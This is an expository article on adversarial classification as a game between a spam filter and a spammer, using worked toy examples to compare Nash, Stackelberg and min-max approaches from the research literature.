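# Learning as a game when learner and attacker have different cost functions

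## Learning when the data react to the filter

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes. The usual way to build one is machine learning: somebody collects examples whose classes people already know, and an algorithm fits the program to them. An email spam filter is a classifier with two classes, spam and legitimate mail. Most fitting methods assume that tomorrow's inputs will resemble the examples, and spammers break that assumption on purpose. They find out what the filters block and write something else. Some researchers therefore treat spam filtering as a game between two parties. The *learner* chooses the predictive model, here the spam filter, and the *attacker* changes the inputs the model will meet. Here the attacker is the spammer. (Some papers write "defender" for the learner, and "adversary" or "data generator" for the attacker.)

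### One message and one linear filter

A spam filter represents a message such as "cheap pills, click here" as a list of numbers, the *features* x. In the simplest scheme, each word in the vocabulary has one entry in the list, which is 1 if the word occurs in the message and 0 if it doesn't. A linear filter stores a number for each word, its *weight*, and adds up the weights of the words that occur. The sum is the *score*, z = w·x, and the filter labels the message "spam" if the score is positive.

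Suppose the weights are 1.0 for "cheap", 2.0 for "pills", 0.5 for "click", −1.5 for "meeting", −1.0 for "agenda" and 0 for everything else. The pill message scores 3.5 and the filter blocks it. A colleague's "click for the meeting agenda" scores −2.0 and arrives. The features here are single words, but a feature can be anything a program can compute from a message. Brückner (2012) points out in *Prediction Games* that a linear function of suitable features can express any smooth function of the input.

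The weights come from *training*. Each training message carries a *label* y, its true class, which is +1 for spam and −1 for legitimate mail. A *loss* measures how bad a score is, given the label. The most obvious loss counts errors, giving 0 when the sign of the score is right and 1 when it is wrong. Minimising that count is NP-hard, which means that no efficient general algorithm is known, so practitioners minimise a smooth *surrogate loss* instead, such as the logistic loss log(1 + e^(−yz)). The pill message, at z = 3.5, has a logistic loss of 0.03, and a spam message that scored −1.0 would have a loss of 1.31. Because the surrogate slopes everywhere, an algorithm can compute which way to adjust each weight. One common procedure draws a training message at random, changes the weights slightly to reduce its loss, and repeats.

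Training usually minimises the average loss plus a penalty on large weights:

(1/n) Σ loss(w·xᵢ, yᵢ) + ρ_L · ½‖w‖²

The second term is *regularisation*, and the constant ρ_L sets its strength. It is there because a filter can have far more weights than training messages. Brückner and Scheffer (2009), in *Nash Equilibria of Static Prediction Games*, tested filters on two email collections with 329,518 and 160,981 word features, and in most tests they trained on 200 messages at a time. A vast number of filters could then fit the training mail perfectly, some by putting a huge weight on a word that appeared once by chance. The penalty favours filters that spread modest weights over many words, and these tend to do better on new mail.

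A filter that does well on old mail is usually expected to do well on new mail because messages are assumed to be *independent and identically distributed*, meaning that every message, past or future, is a separate draw from one fixed source. If that holds, the average loss on a large pile of old mail is close to the average loss on new mail. The assumption is tolerable for a program that reads handwritten digits, because people do not change how they write digits in response to the program.

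### The sender rewrites the template

The spammer notices that the pill message no longer arrives. They change "pills" to "p1lls", a word with weight 0, and add "meeting agenda" at the bottom. The new score is 1.0 + 0.5 − 1.5 − 1.0 = −1.0, and the filter delivers the message. A reader still sees the same offer. The loss on this message has risen from 0.03 to 1.31, although the filter has not changed.

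Spammers adapt to filters on a large scale. Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer (2012), in *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems*, describe senders who write message templates, which the machines of a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) then fill in and send. They say the senders design these templates to score low with popular filters. They don't measure this, but Brückner did his research in a joint spam-filtering project with a company, STRATO AG, so he had some view of the practice. Each new template changes the distribution of mail. *Security Theater*, a 2018 paper on attacks of this type, treats the result as a form of drift, in which the training data and the data in use move apart and the classifier's predictions get worse.

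Mail also drifts for reasons unrelated to the filter, such as an election or a new product, but the spammer's drift depends on the weights w. If the provider had chosen different weights, the spammer would have chosen different words. So no collection of old mail, however large or recent, is a fair sample of the mail the next filter will receive, because the spammer will write in response to that filter.

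Retraining can block the rewritten spam, but it can also make the filter worse for people who never sent spam, and the spammer is free to rewrite again. Suppose the provider adds the rewritten message to the training mail, with its correct label, and takes one downhill step of size 0.5 on its logistic loss, ignoring the penalty. The step raises the weight of every word in the message by about 0.37. The spam now scores about 1.2, so the filter blocks it. But the colleague's harmless message shares three words with the spam, including "meeting" and "agenda", so its score rises from −2.0 to −0.9.

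Data can change in response to a model without malice, or even a person, behind the change. Brückner gives the example of a model that predicts which drug therapy will succeed. Doctors prescribe based on its predictions, the viruses or bacteria mutate under the drug, and the next patients carry strains that were not in the model's training data.

### Use time and training time

Altering the input to a finished filter, as the spammer above did, is now called *evasion*, while corrupting the examples from which the filter learns is called *poisoning*. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, places poisoning during training and evasion after deployment. Older papers call evasion attacks "exploratory" and poisoning attacks "causative". *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018) gives both pairs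 of names and defines a causative attacker as one who can manipulate both training and test data.

A spammer who opened a few hundred accounts with the provider and marked their own messages as "not spam" would be poisoning the filter. Vassilev and colleagues date the first poisoning attacks on spam classifiers to 2008. Poisoning and evasion call for different defences. *Security Theater* notes that careful curation of the training data can keep poison out, whereas mail that arrives once the filter is in use is often unlabelled, which makes evasion hard to detect. The games in the following sections concern evasion.

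When a provider retrains its filter, spam written to evade the old filter becomes part of the training data for the new one. Brückner handles this by treating the contest as a series of separate games in which both sides care only about the current round. The spammer writes a message to get it delivered, and any effect on the next filter is a by-product. His reason is that spammers rent botnets and want each campaign to pay for itself. He gives no data for this belief about spammers, but it is plausible.

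Evasion is limited because the altered attack must still work. Malware that gets past a scanner is useless if it no longer runs, and spam is useless if nobody can tell what it is selling. The attacker's *manipulation cost* is what they lose by changing a message, including lost *attractiveness*, the response or revenue the message would have earned if delivered.

### The contest as a game

In game theory a *player* is a party with a choice to make. The learner chooses the weights, and the attacker chooses how to alter the spam. In reality there are many providers and a great many spammers. Brückner merges each side into a single player, on the ground that senders have no quarrel with each other about getting mail through. (Two spammers selling the same pills do compete for buyers, but they would both like a weaker filter.)

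Each player tries to minimize a *cost function*, which depends on both players' choices. The table below gives invented costs for both players. The provider can run a light, moderate or heavy filter, which adds 0, 3 or 6 to its cost in lost legitimate mail. Spam that gets through adds to that cost. The spammer can stop sending, disguise the offer as before, or bury it in so much ordinary text that far more spam gets through but nobody buys. A campaign costs the spammer 3, and disguised spam earns 1 for each unit of harm it does in the inbox. A negative cost is a profit. Each cell lists the learner's cost first and the attacker's second.

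| | Stop sending | Disguise the offer | Bury the offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light filter | 0, 0 | 4, −1 | 9, 3 |
| Moderate filter | 3, 0 | 5, 1 | 8, 3 |
| Heavy filter | 6, 0 | 6, 3 | 7, 3 |

A *best response* is the choice that minimises a player's own cost, given the other player's choice. The spammer's best response to the light filter is to disguise the offer, which earns a profit of 1. The spammer's best response to either of the other filters is to give up.

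In a *zero-sum game*, one player's gain always equals the other's loss, as it would if the spammer's only aim were to harm the provider. In a *general-sum game*, the costs need not be opposites. The game in the table is general-sum because if a spammer facing the light filter switches from disguising to burying, both players end up worse off, which can't happen in a zero-sum game.

The *min-max strategy* minimizes the learner's worst possible cost. The highest costs in the three rows are 9, 8 and 7, so a min-max provider runs the heavy filter, and its cost is at most 7 whatever the spammer does.

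A *Nash equilibrium* is a pair of choices from which neither player can gain by changing only their own. In this example, it is the light filter and disguised spam. The provider's cost is 4 and would be higher with either of the other filters, and the spammer would earn less by doing anything else. The concept suits contests in which each side must choose before seeing the other's choice.

A *Stackelberg equilibrium* is the outcome when one player commits first, foreseeing the other's best response. A provider who must choose the filter first, and knows the spammer will study it, should pick the moderate one. The spammer then no longer gains from spamming and stops, and the provider's cost is 3. Going back to the light filter once the spam has stopped would lower this cost further, but the spam would then return, so the provider benefits from being unable to switch.

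### What should the learner prepare for?

The min-max provider in the table chose the heavy filter because of the last column, where the spammer buries the offer. A spammer who wants money would never do this, because it costs 3 and earns nothing, while stopping costs nothing. Against the actual spammer, who wants money, the heavy filter costs the provider 6 in lost legitimate mail, while the other two approaches cost 4 and 3. But the heavy filter is the right choice against a vandal willing to accept a cost of 3 to do damage, because the light filter would then cost the provider 9.

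Brückner and Scheffer start with an example in which the filter minimises its error rate, while the spam sender tries to maximise revenue from the spam. They write that these aims are "conflicting, but not the exact negatives of each other". Much of the earlier work they cite had computed min-max solutions. They grant that such filters beat ones that ignore the attacker, but argue that min-max is too pessimistic about an opponent who is pursuing their own interests. Brückner and colleagues later made the same observation about fraud. A criminal who wants the most profit from stolen account details does not have the exact opposite goal to an email provider, which wants to catch nearly all spam while blocking almost no legitimate mail.

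If the attacker wants something other than to maximize the learner's loss, the learner has to work out which attacks to prepare for. This problem still matters for models much larger than a 2009 spam filter. Ehrenberg, Ganz and Rosenfeld (2024) study it for neural networks that classify images in *Adversaries with Incentives*. They note that an attacker may be able to make a network mistake a panda for a gibbon, but that this gives no reason to think anyone would want to. Someone who tampers with road signs gains more by turning "stop" into "yield" than by turning "no left turn" into "right turn only".

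Preparing for every conceivable mistake lowers accuracy when no attack comes. In one of their tests, on a standard collection of small photographs, a network trained against the worst case classified 79.8% of untouched images correctly, compared with 93.1% for the same kind of network with ordinary training. They propose that the learner list the goals the attacker might plausibly have and train against those. A list of every possible goal gives min-max training again, and an empty list gives ordinary training. With a list between these extremes, the learner can recover some of the lost accuracy but risks leaving out the attacker's actual goal.

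## What the learner pays and what the spammer gains

The three-by-three table used made-up costs. Training a filter for this contest requires a cost formula for each player that works for any set of word weights and any way of rewriting the mail. Brückner and colleagues wrote such a pair of formulas in 2012.

### The learner's cost

Ideally, the learner would add up its losses on future mail, but nobody has that mail yet. Brückner and colleagues let the attacker rewrite the training mail instead. Each training message xᵢ becomes xᵢ′, and the rewritten collection stands in for the mail that will arrive later. The learner's cost is

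Σ c_L,i · loss(w·xᵢ′, yᵢ) + ρ_L · ½‖w‖²

This is the ordinary training formula with two changes. The losses come from the rewritten messages, and each message has its own weight c_L,i instead of 1/n. These *message weights* are positive, add up to 1 and are separate from the word weights w. The penalty on large w stays, because a rewritten training message is still only a guess at a future one.

A provider can use the message weights to make some errors count for more than others. If the provider misses a spam message, it has to pay to process and store the message, and the recipient spends a second deleting it. If the provider blocks a legitimate message, the recipient may never see an invoice or a job offer, and may move to another provider.

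In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) set the filter's penalty at 1 for missing a spam message and at 10, 100 or 1,000 for blocking a legitimate one. In one test, they ran an ordinary filter on 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spam messages from a linguistics mailing list, with no attacker. Raising the penalty for blocking a legitimate message from 10 to 1,000 increased the number of missed spam messages from 94 to 165 and reduced the number of blocked legitimate messages from 2 to 1. Letting in 71 more spam messages to save one legitimate message is worthwhile if blocking a legitimate message really is a thousand times worse than missing a spam message.

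### The attacker's cost

With logistic losses, the attacker's cost is

Σ c_A,i · log(1 + e^(zᵢ′)) + ρ_A · (1/n) Σ ½‖xᵢ′ − xᵢ‖²

where zᵢ′ = w·xᵢ′ is the score of the rewritten message. The attacker pays for high scores and for changes. The label y does not appear, because the attacker in this model is everyone who sends mail, honest people included, and every sender wants their message to arrive.

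For a legitimate message, y = −1, so the learner's loss log(1 + e^(−yz)) becomes log(1 + e^z), the same as the spammer's. The colleague's message about the agenda, with its score of −2.0, gives both players a loss of 0.13. Both would prefer a lower score, although they may give the message different weights.

For a spam message, the learner's loss is log(1 + e^(−z)), which falls as the score z rises, while the attacker's loss grows. The table shows both losses for the pill message.

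| Score of the pill message | Learner's loss | Attacker's loss |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 (original) | 0.03 | 3.53 |
| −1.0 (rewritten) | 1.31 | 0.31 |
| −2.0 (rewritten further) | 2.13 | 0.13 |

In a zero-sum game, every row would add up to the same total. These rows add up to about 3.6, 1.6 and 2.3. Pushing the score from −1.0 to −2.0 raises the learner's loss by 0.81 but saves the attacker only 0.19. A vandal would keep going. A sender who just wants to get through will stop once the next change costs more than it saves. (The learner's extra 0.81 is partly an artefact of the surrogate loss, since the spam is in the inbox at either score.)

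The last term in the attacker's formula is the manipulation cost, half the squared distance between the old message and the new one. When the spammer turned "pills" into "p1lls" and added "meeting agenda", four features changed by 1 each, so the manipulation cost was 2. The rewriting cut the attacker's loss by 3.2, so it was worth doing for this message if ρ_A was below 1.6.

Squared distance is smooth, which helps prove that the game has only one equilibrium, but it is a crude measure of the damage to an advertisement. The spammer could have deleted "pills" instead of disguising it. The score would be the same and only three entries would change, so under this formula deleting the product's name counts as less damage than misspelling it.

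The formula also allows changes that no sender can make. For example, the entry for "pills" can drop from 1 to 0.4, although a message either contains the word or doesn't. Because the model treats honest senders as part of the attacker, it assumes they tone down their mail too, which makes the learner's job easier. A company that sends newsletters may do this in practice, but a colleague arranging a meeting won't.

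In their spam tests, Brückner and colleagues gave every message the same weight for both players because they had no information about individual costs. They tried to estimate the attacker's parameter, ρ_A, by holding back some newer mail and checking which value produced the best filter, but the value made almost no difference on that mail. They used 8 for the logistic version. The choice had more effect on the later mail they used for testing, which a provider wouldn't have when choosing ρ_A.

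### Where the sales pitch comes in

So far the attacker's formula does not include money. A modeller can include attractiveness in the manipulation cost, in the message weights or in a separate revenue term.

The manipulation cost could reflect the strength of the sales pitch by assigning higher costs to changes that weaken it. Removing "pills" might have a cost of 5 and removing "here" a cost of 0.1. This would account for the harm of deleting the product's name. But the formula adds the manipulation cost to the loss, so a weakened pitch counts against the spammer even when the filter blocks the message, although a blocked message earns nothing however good its pitch is.

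A template advertising an expensive drug can have a larger message weight, c_A,i, than one advertising a cheap ringtone, and the attacker will then be willing to alter it more to get it through. The weight could in principle depend on the rewritten text, but Brückner and colleagues replace it with a constant to make the game computable. A message therefore keeps its original weight even if rewriting removes the offer.

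A revenue term multiplies what a message would earn by the probability that it arrives. This is closest to how the business works. Suppose a spammer can choose the strength s of the pitch, starting from 0 for a message that offers nothing. Strong pitches use the words that filters look for. If the filter puts a weight w on pitch strength, let the message arrive with probability 1/(1 + e^(ws−2)). A message that arrives earns s, so the expected profit per message is

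s / (1 + e^(ws−2))

Here are some values for w = 1.

| Pitch strength s | Share that arrives | Profit per message sent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88% | 0 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.73 |
| 2 | 50% | 1.00 |
| 3 | 27% | 0.81 |
| 4 | 12% | 0.48 |

For any w, the profit peaks where its derivative with respect to s is zero, which gives (ws − 1) · e^(ws−2) = 1. The solution is ws = 2. Half the mail then arrives, so the profit is 2/w times one half, or 1/w. A spammer who only wanted delivery would choose s = 0, get 88% of the mail through and earn nothing.

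What counts as the learner's worst case depends on what the learner is counting. If it counts missed messages, the worst case is s = 0, an inbox full of messages that sell nothing. If it counts the harm done by the response to the spam, such as people buying fake medicine, its cost from spam is the spammer's profit, and the two sides are opposed again. (The learner also pays for blocked legitimate mail, but the spammer can't change that.)

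The two ways of counting also give different answers about whether a stricter filter helps. If the provider doubles w from 1 to 2, the spammer's best pitch drops from 2 to 1 and the profit from 1 to 0.5, but half the spam still arrives. A provider that counts missed messages would conclude that the change had achieved nothing.

Brückner and colleagues prove that an equilibrium exists when each player's cost is convex (bowl-shaped) in that player's own choice. The revenue term here makes the spammer's cost non-convex, so the proof does not apply. The cost is the profit curve turned upside down, and the profit curve rises, falls and then flattens out towards zero.

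### Paying by the word

Dalvi and colleagues had already given the spammer a very simple income in 2004. Their spammer gains 20 for each spam message that gets through and nothing from what happens to legitimate mail. The cost of changing a message depends on the version of the game. In one version, the spammer can only add words, at 1 each. In another, each added character costs 0.1. In a third, the spammer swaps words for synonyms from WordNet, an electronic thesaurus, at 1 per swap. The spammer looks for the cheapest set of changes that gets a message past the filter and makes them if they cost less than 20 in total. Otherwise, the spammer sends the message unchanged.

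Before any attack, the ordinary filter missed 94 of the 481 spam messages on the linguistics list. Once the spammer could add words, it missed all 481. Dalvi and colleagues then computed a filter that accounts for such additions, and it missed 93. The new filter did less well when the spammer could replace words with synonyms, missing 164 messages, compared with 408 for the ordinary filter.

The new filter also blocked fewer legitimate messages, none instead of 2 in the word-adding game. This is because the spammer it expects hardly ever sends undisguised spam, so a message that looks like undisguised spam is probably legitimate. For the same reason, the filter lets undisguised spam through whenever a disguise would have cost less than 20, so a spammer who didn't bother with disguises would do very well against it.

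The model assumes that each side knows the other's costs and that the spammer knows the filter's weights. Dalvi and colleagues admit that this is unlikely, but think that each side can make a rough guess. The model also values every delivered message at a flat 20, whatever it says, which is a bigger problem for a spammer who cares about revenue. The same problem arises in fraud. A later paper with a similar title, *Adversarial classification* (2018), gives the example of fraudsters who learn that a huge transaction attracts attention and switch to smaller, more frequent ones. Each successful fraud then earns less, much as a spam message with a weaker pitch does.

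Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, dropped the assumption that the spammer knows the filter. Their attacker sends messages to a test account and sees which ones arrive. The attacker starts from an ideal message xᵃ, the email that makes the best sales pitch, and any other message x costs

a(x) = Σ aᵢ |xᵢ − xᵢᵃ|

where aᵢ says how much feature i matters. Removing the product's name would have a high aᵢ. The *minimal adversarial cost* of a filter is the lowest a(x) among all the messages it lets through. It measures how far the filter forces a particular spammer away from the ideal message.

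In the experiments every aᵢ was 1, so the product's name counted for no more than any other word. Lowd and Meek proved that, with equal costs and features that are either 0 or 1, their search finds a message whose cost is at most twice the minimum. They trained two linear filters, naive Bayes and maximum entropy, on 500,000 Hotmail messages that volunteers had labelled, and gave the attacker a list of 23,000 English words. The median disguise changed 23 words for naive Bayes and 10 for maximum entropy, and finding it took a median of 261,000 and 119,000 test messages respectively. With a list of only the 1,000 most common words, the search took about 25,000 and 10,000 test messages, and the disguises changed a few more words. These medians exclude the 16% and 28% of runs in which the search never started.

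This attacker never gives up, however many changes a disguise takes. With the full word list, the largest disguise took 723 changes, and probably little of the sales pitch survived. The minimal adversarial cost reflects the size of that effort, but the model includes no income to compare it with, so it can't be used to predict whether a spammer would bother. In the pitch-strength example, the spammer always weighs delivery against income.

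### Swapping one word for another

Counting changed words can also overstate the cost of evasion. Li and Vorobeychik pointed out in *Feature Cross-Substitution in Adversarial Classification* (2014) that a spammer can often replace a word with an equivalent, such as "money" with "cash" or "clearance" with "claerance". If both words are features and each changed feature has a cost of 1, the swap has a cost of 2, because it removes one word and adds the other. They instead group equivalent features, and their formula assigns zero cost to a swap within a group.

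A comparison of the two costs used emails from the company Enron, with misspellings as the equivalents. Attacks had a much lower cost when swaps were free, and the gap grew with the number of equivalents per word. The attacker has one limited budget for changes and another for test messages, and sends the original message if it finds no disguise within those budgets, so lower swap costs let more spam through.

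Filter designers often keep only the words that best separate spam from legitimate mail. If a filter keeps "money" and drops "cash", the spammer can easily get around it by writing "cash" instead. Li and Vorobeychik found that a filter facing an attacker should generally use more words than ordinary tests suggest. They also tried treating each group of equivalents as a single feature, so that "pills" and "p1lls" would count as the same word, and this made the filters considerably harder to evade.

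Treating swaps as free probably errs in the other direction. A reader can understand "p1lls", but it looks dubious, and some people who would have bought "pills" won't buy "p1lls". The true cost is presumably between 0 and 2, but none of these papers measures it.

Li and Vorobeychik (2018), in *Evasion-Robust Classification on Binary Domains*, put most of these attackers into one formula. The attacker minimises

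β · r(score) + η · (manipulation cost)

where r never falls as the score rises. With β = 0, and a requirement that the message gets through, this is the attacker of Lowd and Meek with a budget added. Such an attacker stops as soon as the filter lets the message pass. With β and η both equal to 1, the attacker can keep lowering the score after that, as in the logistic formula, which makes sense for someone who isn't sure exactly where the filter draws the line.

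Every version that measures distance needs a message to measure from. Li and Vorobeychik assume that each spam message in the training data is what its sender would ideally have sent. But spammers wrote those messages to get past earlier filters, so many of them are already disguised. If the training data contain "p1lls", then "p1lls" counts as the spammer's first choice, and changing it back to "pills" adds to the spammer's cost.

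### What spam has earned

The available figures on spam income are old and describe whole campaigns rather than changes of wording. In March and April 2008, researchers who had placed their own machines inside the Storm botnet followed a pharmacy campaign of about 348 million messages. Mail servers accepted roughly 24% of them. The campaign drew 10,522 visits to a harmless copy of the shop that the researchers had set up, and 28 visitors reached the purchase page, or one for every 12.4 million messages sent. A campaign like this can still be profitable if sending costs almost nothing.

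Very little of this mail reached an inbox. In the researchers' own test accounts, Gmail put 0.007% of the pharmacy messages in the inbox, Yahoo 0.002% and Hotmail none. In the pitch-strength example, by contrast, the best pitch gets half the mail through, because of the 2 in the delivery formula. If the filter is much stricter, so that the probability of delivery is 1/(1 + e^(ws+8)), the best pitch gets about 0.012% through, though the spammer still does better with some pitch than with none.

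The same botnet sent fake greeting cards to get people to install malicious software. About 8% of visitors to the greeting-card sites ran the program, while only 0.3% of the pharmacy visitors went to the purchase page. The value of a delivered message therefore depends heavily on what happens after the click, which a cost function based only on the message's words leaves out.

A message's value to the spammer also depends on whether the customer orders again. Krebs on Security (2012), a news site, reported on a study of three pharmacy programs that advertised through spam. Repeat orders brought in 27% of average revenue at GlavMed, 38% at SpamIt and between 9% and 23% at Rx-Promotion. A revenue term that counts only the first sale will therefore undervalue a message that wins a regular customer, who can presumably reorder without another message getting past the filter.

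## Where min-max training is right and where it fails

A provider rarely knows what a spam message earns, so it can't fill in the attacker's cost formula with much confidence. Min-max training does without that formula. The learner decides which rewritings of the mail to allow for, then looks for the filter whose worst outcome is least bad:

min over w of ( max over x in X of C(w, x) )

Here x is the whole collection of mail after the attacker has rewritten it, X is the set of rewritings the learner allows for, and C is the learner's cost. Let w* be the filter with the smallest worst-case cost over X, and let V be that cost. If the learner uses w*, its cost is at most V for any rewriting the attacker picks from X, whatever the attacker's reasons for picking it.

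The ceiling V holds only if the attacker's action is in the set X. The learner also has to compute C on rewritten training mail, so V limits the cost only on that mail, and the cost on new mail can be higher.

### Two classical min-max classifiers

Lanckriet, El Ghaoui and colleagues (2002), in *A Robust Minimax Approach to Classification*, consider the worst case over probability distributions. Their *minimax probability machine* assumes only that the mean and covariance of each class are known. The covariance describes how much the features vary and how they vary together. The method picks the linear boundary with the smallest worst-case probability of error.

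The method relies on the theorem that if a class's mean score is d standard deviations from the boundary, on the correct side, at most 1/(1 + d²) of the class can fall on the wrong side. Some distribution reaches this limit. Suppose spam scores have a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1, and the filter blocks everything above 0. Then d = 3, so at most 10% of the spam gets through. If the scores followed a bell curve, about 0.13% would get through.

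Assuming a bell curve for both classes would give exactly the same boundary but a lower predicted error, so the pessimism here affects only the guaranteed accuracy and not the filter. In an earlier paper, *Minimax Probability Machine*, Lanckriet, Bhattacharyya and colleagues tested the method on standard data sets with no attacker. On breast cancer records, the linear version guaranteed 84.4% accuracy and achieved 97.2%. On diabetes records, it guaranteed only 31.2%, less than the 50% a coin toss would guarantee, but achieved 73.8%.

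The guarantee doesn't cover the spammer of the earlier sections, who can move the mean by putting "p1lls" in every message. *Nightmare at Test Time* (Globerson and Roweis, 2006) allows for deliberate changes by assuming that an attacker may delete up to K features, here words, from each message before the filter reads it. The worst deletion for a given filter is easy to find, because it removes the K words that contribute most to the correct answer. Fitting the weights against this deletion is a quadratic program, a type of problem that standard software can solve efficiently.

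Deleting "pills" and "cheap" lowers the pill message's score from 3.5 to 0.5 under the filter from the first section. A filter with weights of 1.2, 1.2 and 1.1 for "cheap", "pills" and "click" would also score the full message at 3.5, but the worst two deletions would leave 1.1. Training against deletion therefore favours filters that don't depend on a few words. It doesn't protect against a spammer who adds "meeting agenda", because X contains only deletions.

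Globerson and Roweis trained on 50 messages at a time from a public collection of 4,601 emails. Their filter made fewer errors than a support vector machine, a standard linear classifier, even when they deleted no words. They suggest this happened because the mail varied over time or because the support vector machine had overfitted its few training messages. Part of the benefit may therefore come from better regularisation, which would help a provider even with no attacker. On 5,000 emails from one author's mailbox, the advantage lasted up to about 20 deleted words. After that, both filters did no better than labelling everything legitimate.

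### When different costs still leave a zero-sum game

Min-max training can still give the right answer when the two players' costs differ considerably. Suppose the learner's cost is L(w, x) + R(w) and the attacker's is −L(w, x) + M(x). Any increase in L raises the learner's cost and lowers the attacker's by the same amount. R appears only in the learner's cost and depends only on the filter w, as a penalty on large weights does. M appears only in the attacker's cost and depends only on the rewriting x, and might include the rent for a botnet.

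A learner looking for a best response takes x as given, so M(x) is just a constant, and subtracting it from the learner's cost doesn't change which filter is cheapest. In the same way, R(w) is a constant for an attacker looking for a best response to w. Both players therefore behave as if they were fighting over a single quantity,

L(w, x) + R(w) − M(x)

which the learner wants to make small and the attacker wants to make large. A Nash equilibrium is a *saddle point* of this quantity, a pair (w*, x*) at which no other filter would lower it and no other rewriting would raise it. If a saddle point exists, w* is a min-max choice for the combined quantity.

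We can check whether a table of costs has this form by adding the two players' costs in each cell. If it does, L cancels and leaves R(w) + M(x), so moving from one column to another must change the sum by the same amount in every row. Here are the sums for the first two columns of the table in the first section.

| | Stop sending | Disguise the offer |
|---|---|---|
| Light filter | 0 + 0 = 0 | 4 − 1 = 3 |
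| Moderate filter | 3 + 0 = 3 | 5 + 1 = 6 |
| Heavy filter | 6 + 0 = 6 | 6 + 3 = 9 |

Disguising adds 3, the price of a campaign, in every row, so these columns pass. Subtracting that 3 from the learner's costs in the second column gives 1, 2 and 3. The worst values for the three filters are then 1, 3 and 6, so min-max picks the light filter, which is also the filter in the Nash equilibrium.

The learner has to include M in this calculation. Suppose the spammer could also pay people 100 to write every message by hand, which would do 20 units of harm under the light filter, 10 under the moderate one and none under the heavy one. Adding the filter's own cost brings the provider's total cost to 20, 13 and 6. A provider that ran min-max on its own costs would now choose the heavy filter, to guard against someone spending 100 to gain 20. Once the 100 is subtracted from the spammer's gain, the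 handwritten campaign isn't worthwhile for the spammer, and the light filter is still the best choice.

Including M weakens the guarantee, though, because the learner's cost is now at most the saddle value plus whatever the attacker spends. With the light filter the saddle value is 1, so a spammer who spends 3 can raise the provider's cost to 4, and one willing to spend 100 can raise it to 20.

The equivalence can also fail if the provider has to choose first. The spammer's choice then depends on the filter, so M does too and is no longer a constant for the provider. In the first section, committing to the moderate filter cost the provider 3, against 4 for the light one. The combined quantity reverses this ranking, at 3 for the moderate filter and 1 for the light one, because the spammer's spending on the campaign counts as a gain for the provider. This problem disappears if M is zero. The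 attacker then replies to any filter with the rewriting that maximises L, which is also the worst case for L + R, so a learner who commits first should choose the min-max filter.

### Paying for false alarms

Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio analyse a game of this kind in *A Game-Theoretical Approach for Finding Optimal Strategies in an Intruder Classification Game*. A spy attacks a file server H times, and the defender classifies an intruder as a spy if it attacks the server T or more times. The spy gains a fixed amount per attack and loses a fixed amount if caught. The defender's gains and losses are the reverse, except that the defender also incurs a penalty for false alarms about a less dangerous intruder who sometimes attacks the same server. That penalty depends only on T, so it is an R(w) term, and the game has no M term.

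In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification*, Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio extend the result to attacks with many features and to every possible classifier. Both sides choose at the same time and know how ordinary users behave. The defender's equilibrium strategy, which is usually a random choice among thresholds, also minimises the defender's worst expected cost. Playing it therefore keeps the defender's expected cost at or below the equilibrium cost, whatever the attacker does. The attacker's payoff, however, can differ from one equilibrium to another.

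The harm to the defender can differ from the attacker's reward in this game. If an attack earns the attacker 5 units and does 8 units of harm, the extra 3 depends only on the attack, so the players' best responses stay the same. This works only because the attacker keeps the reward even when caught, as a publisher of fake news does if people have read the story before a site removes it. Dritsoula and colleagues say that spam doesn't fit, since a blocked message earns nothing. For spam, the extra 3 would arise only if the message got through, which depends on the filter as well as the attack.

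### Losses that don't cancel

The logistic costs of the previous section also fail the test. The penalty on large weights is an R(w) and the manipulation cost is an M(x), so both are allowed. The costs fail because the sum of the learner's and attacker's losses changes with the score, which depends on both the filter and the wording. On legitimate mail the two losses are equal, so they don't cancel.

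Min-max training may also fail when the players give messages different weights. Brückner and colleagues point out that the players' costs may then not be opposite, even if their losses mirror each other. But the learner can still make the game zero-sum by adjusting M if the spammer can rewrite each message separately and at a separate cost. In that case, caring twice as much about one message leads to the same rewriting as halving the cost of changing it.

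The weights do matter when the spammer doesn't have time to disguise every message. Suppose the spammer can disguise only one of two campaigns, one for fake medicine and one for ringtones. The provider most wants to stop the medicine campaign, but the ringtone campaign earns the spammer more. Min-max training prepares the filter for disguised medicine advertisements, but the spammer disguises the ringtone advertisements instead.

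### A filter prepared for the wrong attack

The next table shows how a provider can lose by using min-max when the game fails the test. A narrow filter blocks familiar spam phrases, and a broad one blocks anything that resembles advertising, including some newsletters people want. The spammer can send plain spam, disguise it, or mimic personal mail so closely that the message no longer contains the offer. The costs are again invented, with the learner's listed first and the attacker's second.

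| | Plain | Disguised | Mimicry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow filter | 1, −1 | 2, −3 | 10, 1 |
| Broad filter | 3, −1 | 3, −2 | 6, 1 |

The worst cost is 10 with the narrow filter and 6 with the broad one, so min-max picks the broad filter. But the spammer earns 3 or 2 from disguised spam, depending on the filter, and loses 1 by mimicking, so it will choose disguise. The provider's cost will therefore be 3 with the broad filter, when it would have been only 2 with the narrow one. It doesn't matter here who moves first, since disguise is the spammer's best response to either filter. The provider also doesn't need to know the spammer's exact earnings, as long as it knows that disguise earns the most.

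The two players' costs sum to 0, −1 and 11 in the first row and 2, 1 and 7 in the second. Switching to the broad filter raises the sum by 2 for plain and disguised spam but lowers it by 4 for mimicry. The problem is mimicry, which hurts the provider far more under the narrow filter without giving the spammer any extra benefit.

The broad filter defends against an attack that nobody profits from. In the image tests by Ehrenberg and colleagues, attackers with narrower aims did less damage. The classifier trained against the worst case was right 45.5% of the time when the attacker would accept any mistake, and 69.9% on average when the attacker wanted one particular mistake for each class. That comparison alone doesn't show that a different classifier would have done better against those narrower attackers.

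A learner can also be too cautious about attacks that do happen. When Globerson and Roweis deleted 50 pixels at random from handwritten digits, the best classifier for telling 4 from 7 was one trained to withstand only about 25 worst-case deletions, because random deletions mostly hit pixels that matter little. A spammer chooses which words to delete more cleverly, but probably won't make the worst deletion either, because removing "pills" does the most damage to the filter but also ruins the advertisement.

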